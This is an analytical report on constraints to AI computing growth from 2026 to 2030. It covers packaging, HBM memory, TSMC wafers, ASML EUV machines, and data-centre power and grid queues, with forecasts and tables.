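The supply of wafers seems to have grown more slowly than the computing capacity sold. By Epoch AI's method, about 270,000 wafers were available for chips shipped in 2024, if capacity in late 2023 was around 14,000 wafers a month. About 600,000 were available for 2025, or 2.2 times as many. Computing capacity sold grew 2.7×, so each wafer carried about 1.2 times as much computing power as the year before.

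By the same calculation, the number of available wafers would grow 1.6× to 1.8× in both 2026 and 2027. For sales of computing capacity to keep growing 2.5× a year, computing power per wafer would have to rise 1.4× to 1.6× each year, faster than in 2025. Rubin might achieve that in 2027. But fewer packages fit on each wafer as they get larger, and TSMC plans to increase package size from five times the lithography limit to nine and eventually fourteen.

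TSMC's customers still want more than it can package. In July, Wei described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). The research arm of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, estimated that customers would want about 180,000 wafers a month from TSMC in 2027 (聯合新聞網, *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*). If capacity rises steadily over the year to the levels in the table, it will average about 165,000. Demand would then exceed supply by around 9%, a far smaller gap than memory companies report.

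Packaging remained a constraint after memory became one. TSMC's packaging lines seem to be full, and some would stand idle if memory were much scarcer than packaging. The two shortages are probably close enough in size that expanding the supply of only one would add few chips.

Other companies can do some of the packaging. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) explains that Intel's EMIB-T process embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package and needs no full interposer. Analysts cited in 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* expect Intel to package the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Amazon plans to use a version of Intel's process for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to follow with its TPU v9 a year later. Intel's expected capacity in 2027 would roughly equal the gap between TSMC's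 supply and DIGITIMES's estimate of demand.

Two large packaging companies, ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, are expanding even faster. DIGITIMES expects demand for their CoWoS-like packaging to grow 5.5× in 2027, to 466,000 wafers. Most of the increase is for ordinary server processors from AMD and Nvidia, but their expansion leaves more of TSMC's lines free for AI chips.

Suppliers therefore look able to largely solve the packaging problem by 2028 if their plans hold. The same analysts expect TSMC to reach 260,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and ASE, Amkor and others to reach the equivalent of 110,000. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, promised in October to ensure enough CoWoS capacity for customers. However, more packaging capacity doesn't increase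 the supply of HBM, which chips packaged by Intel also need.

### How long will memory stay scarce?

All three memory companies reported record or near-record demand in autumn 2026, but they disagree about when the shortage will end. Only one of the forecasts below, Epoch AI's from May, comes from outside the industry.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | October 2025 | HBM tight through 2027 |
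| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Memory bottleneck continues through 2027 |
| Micron | September–October 2026 | Much tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in 2026; no end in sight |
| SK hynix | October 2026 | Memory shortage through 2030 |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Market tight through 2028 |

SK hynix moved its forecast date from 2027, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025), to 2030 within a single year. The two forecasts are not fully comparable, since the earlier one was about HBM and the later one about memory in general. Still, a three-year shift in one year makes the company's forecast an unreliable guide to 2030.

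SK hynix (2026) holds this view because the most advanced memory processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. Samsung adds that newer memory itself reduces supply. Its next two generations of HBM have larger dies and need more steps to make the metal wiring, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). Fewer of these larger dies fit on each wafer, so a plant running at full speed produces fewer of them.

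HBM also competes for factory space with ordinary DRAM, which has been more profitable. Prices of ordinary memory have risen so far that companies have less reason to convert lines to HBM, though Micron told investors that a steep rise in HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap in profit margins, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026). AI developers also need ordinary memory for their servers, so they cannot solve the problem just by outbidding PC makers for factory space.

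SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. That probably overstates the shortage, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more, and may ask all three suppliers for the same memory. The company's claim to be sold out through 2029 includes demand still under negotiation, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Signed agreements cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

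Memory companies have strong reasons to predict a long shortage, because such predictions encourage customers to sign long contracts at high prices and support the companies' share prices. Micron, whose president, Manish Bhatia, called memory "the chief constraint in AI", is one of these companies. SK hynix shares rose 10.9% on the day it gave its 2030 forecast. Samsung's fell by as much as 6.2% the next morning, which a Morningstar analyst partly blamed on Samsung's slightly less bullish view of how long the shortage would last, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026).

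Memory makers' profits and contracts show that memory is scarce now. SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 47% a year earlier. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion to secure supply, mostly as cash deposits, and its long-term contracts require them to pay whether or not they take the memory. Buyers would not accept these terms if they could easily get memory elsewhere. Samsung's own phone business made a loss because memory had become so expensive.

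The same evidence is a much weaker guide to 2029 or 2030. Companies sign long contracts based on today's demand, and they could renegotiate if the AI market weakens. Investors seem to doubt the long forecasts. SK hynix shares were still about 50% below their mid-2026 peak after the October rise, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

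### Can the industry make more memory, or use less?

SK hynix is bringing its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more of the newest HBM. The first phase of its larger site at Yongin should start full operation in 2027. Samsung increased investment in its chip division by 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion), though this also pays for processor factories. Micron's new output will start to become significant around the end of 2027. Supply should therefore rise gradually in 2027 and faster from 2028. This fits Samsung's forecast better than SK hynix's, unless demand keeps growing at its recent pace.

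Until recently the suppliers expanded much more slowly than their customers. The five hyperscalers tripled their capital spending between 2024 and 2026, while about 50 makers of chips and other data-centre hardware raised theirs by only half, according to *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, an article from May. The hardware makers feared having idle factories if demand fell. They can clearly afford to build more. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, less than half its operating profit from the third quarter alone, and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders. (Much of that money comes from gains on an investment in another memory company.)

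Large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and even for the lithography machines inside them. SK hynix has more cash than debt and does not need the money, but the offers would protect it because the customer would bear some of the loss if the lines later stood idle. Five-year contracts and cash deposits also protect suppliers against weak demand. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, cited long-term contracts when he raised the company's construction budget. But customers' money cannot make a cleanroom ready much sooner, so it will mostly affect supply from 2028 onwards.

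Chip designers can also relax their memory requirements. Nvidia reportedly cut the memory speed it requires for Rubin by 13% so that more of its suppliers' HBM would qualify. That could let Nvidia ship more chips, though each would be slower at work that depends on memory. The world total in H100e could keep growing despite this, because H100e measure only arithmetic performance.

Software can reduce the memory that each request needs. Shares of the memory companies briefly fell in March 2026 when Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that does this, but the shortage has continued. Demand for AI is growing so fast that developers are likely to use any memory they save to serve more requests.

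## Could chip factories and lithography machines become the limit?

Chip factories did little to limit AI in 2024 and 2025 because AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. They are running out of wafers to gain this way at the 3-nanometre generation, which nearly all new AI chips use. Only one company makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the supply of these machines could become the limit around 2030.

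### Making a processor die

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a 12-inch silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and exposes it to light patterned by a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines then etch away or deposit material along the pattern. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through thousands of steps and about 70 of these exposures. The finished wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies. (The "3 nanometres" is the name of a generation and does not give the size of any particular part.)

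TSMC makes about 90% of the world's wafers at the 5-nanometre generation and finer, though Epoch AI considers 85% to 95% plausible. Its only competitors are Samsung and Intel, and both are behind it technically. The lead matters especially for AI chips because their large dies are more likely to be ruined by a flaw. Designers also fit each chip to one company's process, so switching manufacturers means redoing much of the design. Shortages may still push some designers to try. Tesla plans to have both TSMC and Samsung make its next two AI chips, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026).

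### From decision to output

A new fab takes two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. TSMC gave these dates for its new 3-nanometre fabs on its October 2026 results call:

| Fab | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | on schedule | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | building finished, machines going in | third quarter of 2027 |
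| Tainan, additional fab | newly announced | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | on schedule | 2028 |

The additional Tainan fab would start about a year and a half after its announcement, presumably because TSMC had already done some preparation. Even at that pace, a decision made in late 2026 adds almost no wafers before 2028.

Until then, TSMC has to get more from its existing buildings. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and moving some work between generations. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to run above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for about two years. Conversion also reduces the capacity available for some AI chips, since Nvidia's Blackwell uses the 5-nanometre family.

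### The reserve at 3 nanometres

Epoch AI estimates wafer production from TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives a world total of about 445,000. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's own output that quarter at 385,000, about 4% below the 400,000 estimated from revenue.

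Epoch AI estimates by this method that the four largest American designers used about 11% of leading-edge wafers over 2024 and 2025, close to the 12% for 2025 alone. The fabs were busy during this period, but most of their leading-edge wafers went into other companies' products.

AI is taking over 3-nanometre production faster than the average suggests. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3-nanometre dies, as do the processors and network switches in Rubin's racks. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phone makers are moving to the 2-nanometre process, partly by choice and partly because they can't get enough 3-nanometre wafers. Once they have left, AI chip designers will have almost no buyers outside AI to outbid. They couldn't use spare 2-nanometre wafers until they had chips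 designed for that process.

Weak phone sales could free up some wafers in the meantime. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026 would make about 1.5 million TPUv7s, if memory and packaging were available. That is about 3.5 million H100e, or a little over a tenth of the capacity likely to be sold in 2026. Growth of 2.5× a year would produce a gain of that size in about six weeks.

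### When AI would need most of the wafers

AI needs fewer extra wafers than the growth in computing suggests, because each wafer yields more computing every year. Its share of supply after t years is

share = 12% × (growth of computing sold ÷ growth of computing per wafer ÷ growth of wafer supply)ᵗ

On the current trend, the amount of AI computing capacity sold grows 2.5× a year. Sales in 2025 give a rough estimate of how fast computing per wafer is growing. Capacity sold grew 2.7× that year, while wafer supply grew about 1.5×. If AI's share of wafers barely changed, each wafer yielded almost 1.8 times as much computing as in 2024. But part of that gain came from Nvidia selling far fewer H20s, which use a full-size die but deliver little computing, so 1.5× is a more reasonable annual rate to project forward.

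Wafer supply grew 53% in 2025 as a whole, but Epoch AI's table shows only 30% growth between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. If supply keeps growing 30% a year, AI's share would grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.28 a year. It would reach 20% in 2027, 42% in 2030, 53% in 2031 and 88% in 2033, and the trend couldn't continue much longer after that.

| Computing per wafer grows | Wafer supply grows | AI's share in 2027 | AI's share in 2030 | Passes half in |
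|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.3× | 20% | 42% | 2031 |
| 1.25× | 1.3× | 28% | over 100% | 2029 |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 15% | 20% | 2039 |

The scenario in the last row is conceivable in the short run. Judging by the revenue shares it reported, TSMC's revenue from wafers at 5 nanometres and finer was more than 50% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of higher prices. Supply seems unlikely to keep growing that fast until 2030, because the number of lithography machines it depends on is increasing by only about a quarter a year.

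The first row's starting share of 15% for 2026 may also be too low. If TSMC made 3-nanometre wafers no faster that year than in late 2025, AI's 60% would be about 950,000 wafers, or 19% of the world's leading-edge supply, excluding Blackwell chips. Part of the difference arises because SemiAnalysis also counts the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers.

### What EUV machines do

About 20 of the 70 exposures on a 3-nanometre wafer use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is short enough to print the smallest features. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines for chip production.

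EUV light is difficult to produce and control. In each machine, a laser hits a falling droplet of tin three times. The first two pulses shape the droplet, and the third makes it emit the light. Glass would absorb EUV light, so the machine directs it with mirrors made of many very thin layers. According to Patel, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, with accelerations of up to nine times that of gravity. Each new layer has to line up with those below it to within about 3 nanometres.

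ASML depends on a few specialised suppliers for its EUV machines. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand of its employees do this work. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. After testing a machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months reassembling it. A competitor would have to master each of these parts and then produce them reliably. ASML had EUV light working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get the machines into mass production.

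ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, to about 110. In October it said even this would not meet demand and that it was looking for ways to make more in 2028. Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030.

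### How many gigawatts the machines allow

Patel estimated that supplying one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of memory. At 20 exposures each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million exposures on EUV machines, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Most of the other exposures must be for memory, so a shortage of EUV machines would limit the production of memory as well as processors.

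He assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. He expects about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

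The arithmetic is right, but the assumed machine speed looks low. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. At 230 wafers an hour, a single machine could nearly supply the chips for a gigawatt of computing capacity, and the ceiling would be three times as high.

Production suggests that Patel's figure is closer for the machines now in use, many of which are older and slower. The world made about 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2025. Even at 20 EUV exposures per wafer, they would have needed only 77 million exposures. About 250 machines running at 75 wafers an hour could do almost 150 million, which leaves room for memory, newer processes and development. At the rated speed they could do 450 million, so most of the fleet would have been idle while chipmakers were trying to buy more machines. Upgrades can still raise the average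 speed. ASML's service revenue beat its forecast by about €400 million in the third quarter, largely because customers bought upgrades.

Patel's figure of 61,000 wafers per gigawatt may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped in 2025 used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers. Those chips would draw about 12 gigawatts if they were all as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, which works out to about 33,000 wafers per gigawatt. Patel's count probably includes the surrounding processors and switches. If the lower figure applied to Rubin, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 lithography machines and the ceiling would rise by 40%.

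ASML's newer plans change the total only slightly. Patel counted 250 to 300 machines in use in early 2026. Adding ASML's planned output gives 730 to 780 by the end of 2030, if output stays at 110 a year after 2028. Because machines delivered during 2030 will do little that year, the table counts only those in place at the start of each year, beginning with 275 in 2026. The second column is projected from 12 gigawatts in 2025, on the assumption that computing sold grows 2.5× a year and computing per watt grows 1.33× a year.

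| Year | New AI chips on trend (GW) | EUV machines | Most they could supply (GW) | Share of machines AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 | 275 | 79 | 29% |
| 2027 | 42 | 340 | 97 | 43% |
| 2028 | 79 | 425 | 121 | 65% |
| 2029 | 148 | 535 | 153 | 97% |
| 2030 | 278 | 645 | 184 | 151% |

On Patel's assumptions, the current trend could not last beyond 2029. If computing per watt improves 1.5× a year instead, AI would need 84% of the machines in 2030 and would run out of them about a year later. Either way, AI would first have to displace nearly every other user of advanced chips and memory, so growth would probably slow before AI needed all the machines.

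The research arm of Enverus, an energy-data company, expects far less, projecting 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. It puts AI's share of EUV exposures at 20% to 25% in 2025 and about 30% in 2030. By Patel's ratio, 30% of the machines in the table would supply about 55 gigawatts. Enverus's projection of 25 gigawatts is only about double what chipmakers sold in 2025, so it looks too low unless demand weakens badly.

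Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines, which can work without EUV. Patel thinks this may happen if computing becomes valuable enough, but that the chips would be much worse than their arithmetic speed suggests, because a model spread over more and weaker chips spends more time moving data between them. But he also says Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, although both use the same process family. Better design and networking made that difference, and designers could reduce the older lines' disadvantage by using some of the same improvements.

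### TSMC's caution

ASML's customers probably held down its output in 2025 more than its suppliers did. A few years earlier, ASML had planned capacity for 90 EUV machines by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, twice as many as it shipped. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

Like the memory makers, TSMC worries about being left with idle factories. Patel says it prefers to give new capacity to ordinary server processors over AI chips because it considers that market more stable. This caution has already left customers with fewer chips than they wanted. In Patel's account, which is partly guesswork, Google asked for many more TPU wafers in late 2025, after Nvidia had made its commitments, and TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026.

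In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC now plans to spend $60 to $64 billion in 2026, up from about $40 billion in 2025. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach its target, it must spend $19 to $23 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third.

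TSMC can afford to expand. Its third-quarter revenue rose 41% from a year earlier to $46.7 billion, and two-thirds of that was left after production costs. According to 聯合新聞網, Wei said that close to 20 plants were under construction and that he did not want to "leave food on the table for others". TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. It is also still adding 3-nanometre fabs, although it normally stops expanding a generation once it has reached its target. It is also discussing whether it could run Terafab, a factory Elon Musk plans to build.

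But TSMC left its 2026 budget unchanged in October while raising its sales forecast to 44% growth. Wei described its planning for 2027 as prudent because high component prices are hurting sales of consumer devices. TSMC also sends its own staff to check how American data centres are progressing and whether they will have power, and Wei said the reports so far were good. Analysts' forecasts for TSMC's 2027 spending average about $75 billion and go as high as $90 billion. That would be 20% to 45% more than in 2026, while the hyperscalers have been raising their budgets by 70% a year.

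TSMC does not need to grow as fast as its customers, because better designs get more computing from each wafer. It also has reason to doubt that their orders will keep growing at this pace. If the biggest buyers slow their spending, "chipmakers would feel it quickly", the market analyst Zavier Wong said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). The fabs TSMC starts now will open in 2028 or later, when the hyperscalers may no longer be able to raise their budgets so fast.

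## Can electricity and data centres be supplied fast enough?

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts (GW) of electricity to run at full power. If sales of computing capacity keep growing 2.5× a year, the chips sold in 2026 will need about another 30 GW, and those sold in 2028 will need more than 100 GW. American grids connect new sites too slowly for this, so developers have begun to generate their own power. That will probably be enough through 2027, with delays at some sites. The amounts needed from 2028 on will be much harder to supply.

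### From chips to gigawatts

A chip's rated power is the most electricity it draws. In January 2026, Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of each type of AI chip by the number sold and got a total of more than 10 GW, about twice what New York City uses on average.

Servers, network equipment and cooling need power too. Chips account for only about 40% of the electricity in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Facility power, the most that a whole site can draw, is therefore

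facility power = rated power of the chips × 2.5

Using this multiplier, Epoch AI estimated that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW, which implies about 12 GW for the chips alone. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. The multiplier comes from one kind of Blackwell rack, so the total could easily be off by several gigawatts.

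Actual consumption is lower because some of the chips have not yet been installed, and AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. But the power supply has to cover the moments when every chip is in use, so planning has to be based on the higher figure.

Estimates for individual sites usually give IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

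### Why power grows more slowly than computing

Newer chips do more computing per watt. By the figures given earlier, a megawatt of GB200s provides 75% more computing than a megawatt of H100s. Nvidia began shipping the two chips about two years apart, so the gain is about 32% a year.

The longer record is similar. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that computing per watt in the leading systems rose 1.34× a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. Epoch AI puts the gain for AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. Power needs then grow at

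2.5 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 1.9× a year

and double about every 13 months, while the computing capacity sold doubles every nine.

The table applies both efficiency rates to the current sales trend. Its figures include cooling, which raises the 12 GW of IT power estimated earlier for the chips sold in 2025 to about 16 GW.

| Chips sold in | Facility power if efficiency rises 34% a year (GW) | If it rises 40% a year (GW) |
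|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 16 |
| 2026 | 30 | 29 |
| 2027 | 56 | 51 |
| 2028 | 104 | 91 |
| 2029 | 194 | 163 |
| 2030 | 362 | 291 |

The last two rows mostly show that the trend can't last that long, and chip factories would probably slow it before then anyway.

About three-quarters of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data is in the United States. If that share holds for new chips, the country would need about 42 GW for those sold in 2027 and 78 GW for those sold in 2028. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

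Owners can also free up power by scrapping old chips. Those sold before 2025, mostly Hoppers, take up about 13 GW. Replacing them with GB200s would produce 75% more computing from the same supply. But 13 GW is less than half of what the chips sold in 2026 need.

Official projections show much slower growth than the trend in the table. The International Energy Agency expects electricity demand from the world's data centres to roughly double by 2030, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. That figure includes ordinary data centres, which grow more slowly. But if the trend in the table continued, AI would need about seven times as much power at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025. If AI started at just a fifth of data-centre demand, its growth alone would more than double the total two years earlier than the agency expects.

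### The largest single sites

The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year, which implies that computing per watt has risen about 1.4× a year, in line with the estimates above.

It is not entirely clear which AI data centre has the largest power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus first in early November, at 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW. A newer edition of Epoch AI's data puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. These estimates come from permits, chip counts and satellite images of cooling equipment, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, which is larger than the gap between the two sites.

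The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. This would be below the trend of doubling every ten months. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, or about 145 MW of IT power, and doubling at that rate gives about 3,000 MW by spring 2028.

Pilz and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading AI computing system would need 9 GW of power by June 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky. Pilz and colleagues concluded that power would probably be the main limit on such systems.

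Developers can spread their chips over many places, so a limit on single sites does not limit the world's total. Training one model across many sites is harder, but Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described in an October 2025 Epoch AI report how a 10 GW training run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

### The queue for the grid

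Before connecting a new power plant or a very large customer, a grid operator simulates how the connection would change the flow of electricity at times of peak demand. If any line or substation would overload, the operator works out the necessary upgrades and their cost. If the developer then decides to go ahead, the utility builds the upgrades.

Connecting power plants to the grid has become very slow. The median plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, compared with less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Reaching a signed agreement alone took 34 months.

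Those figures are for power plants. Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue, and some get through it much faster, since several gigawatt-scale sites have gone from empty land to operation in two years or less. But slow connections for power plants also hurt data centres, because they delay electricity that data centres would buy.

Many requests in these queues are speculative. Operators mostly take requests in order and charge little for them, so developers apply early and often, sometimes for the same project in several places. They eventually withdrew 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In one extreme case, a restudy raised an operating wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million.

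Texas is the clearest example of data centres requesting far more power than a grid now supplies. By October 2025, they had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, for 143.5 GW. By August 2026, large customers had asked for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, while the state's record demand was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The data-centre requests are about 14 times the power that all the AI chips sold worldwide in 2026 would need.

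In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and 158 projects totalling 127.9 GW in its second. It excluded another 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, from its first group study. Even the top tier is more than twice the world's need for 2026, so it must include projects that will be late, smaller than planned or never built.

The research company Uptime Institute expects developers worldwide to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). It therefore expects about 25% of the planned power to be in use. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans.

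A faster queue would not fully solve the problem, because generation is becoming scarce too. ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. PJM, the largest American grid, covers an area from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it failed to buy enough future generating capacity, even though suppliers paid $14.7 billion to secure capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before.

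### Turbines, transformers and construction

A developer that builds its own power plant can avoid the grid queue but has to wait for equipment. The best-known shortage is of large gas turbines. The Power Bill, an unsigned publication, says the wait for a new turbine is about three years and reports that manufacturers are effectively sold out into 2029 or 2030, with about 100 GW under contract at GE Vernova alone. These figures lack independent confirmation.

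Smaller turbines arrive much sooner. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre in Memphis online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Connecting a power plant to an American grid | 55 months (median, 2023) |
| Getting a large gas turbine | about 3 years |
| Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years or less |
| Bringing xAI's first 140 MW online in Memphis | 122 days |

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity before it enters a data centre, are also hard to get. A manager at OpenAI told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own. At another project, a transformer from China had to be rebuilt.

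Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less to build. Data centres also take no longer to build than chip factories. Shortages of electricians and other workers surely delay some projects and raise their costs, but power is a bigger problem because a site that takes two years to build may wait longer than that for electricity.

### Ways round the grid

xAI showed how to start without a full grid connection. Colossus 1 opened in mid-2024 with only 8 MW from the grid and about a dozen gas turbines for the rest, according to Latitude Media. The company eventually installed 422 MW of turbines, which it planned to keep as emergency backup once the utility had upgraded its lines.

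Engineers call such plants "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), forecasts that by 2028 more than half of the data centres built each year in the United States will use them. Its full title suggests more than 40 GW by then, but as a question. New suppliers have entered the market, which should help developers that cannot get a large turbine.

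On-site gas power is usually more expensive and less reliable than grid power, because a grid can draw on many other plants when one fails. An isolated site needs spare generators and a gas supply, and at one American project the pipeline had already reached its limit. The turbines also pollute the air nearby. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed its turbines.

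Solar panels and batteries are the other quick sources of supply. The University of Houston expects them, together with gas, to meet rising demand in the short and medium term, while nuclear and advanced geothermal power might contribute later. Batteries discharge within a few hours, so they can power a data centre through an evening peak but not a cloudy week.

Data centres may be able to draw much more power from the existing grid if they use less during a few hours of peak demand. Utilities size the grid for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, went unused half the time. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all at times of peak demand, the American grid could supply another 76 GW without new power plants. That cut is equivalent to switching off for 22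 hours a year. *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Duke University study that makes a similar case.

That number is an upper limit, because spare generation in one state does not help a site in another if the lines between them are full. Operators would also need to agree to the interruptions, and a training run spread over tens of thousands of chips is not easy to pause. Large loads that switch off suddenly can also disrupt the grid. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from the PJM grid.

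Losing 22 hours of computing a year is a very small loss compared with waiting a year for a connection. Batteries could cover many of those hours, so flexible demand looks like the most underused option. ERCOT already connects new power plants quickly if they agree to switch off when the lines are full. This is a large part of why projects move through its queue faster than elsewhere. Other American grids offer this too, but 87% of the capacity in their queues is waiting for a guaranteed connection, mainly because only plants with one can earn payments for being available at peak times.

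Developers can also build in other countries. The Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates should have about 250,000 H100e by December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028, by Epoch AI's estimate from June, which would make it one of the largest in the world. Europe has done much less, and its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. China's difficulty is getting chips. People in the industry there treat electricity as a solved problem, according to the analyst Rui Ma, quoted in Fortune (2025).

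### Are chips waiting for power?

The progress of the largest sites is one way to check how serious the delays are. In June, Epoch AI forecast each site's capacity for the following months. The table compares these forecasts with the newer edition of its data, in millions of H100e.

| Site | Expected in June | For | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 | July 2026 | 1.48 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 | November 2026 | 1.02 |
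| New Carlisle | 0.82 | June 2026 | 0.82 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 | October 2026 | 0.77 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 | June 2026 | 0.77 |

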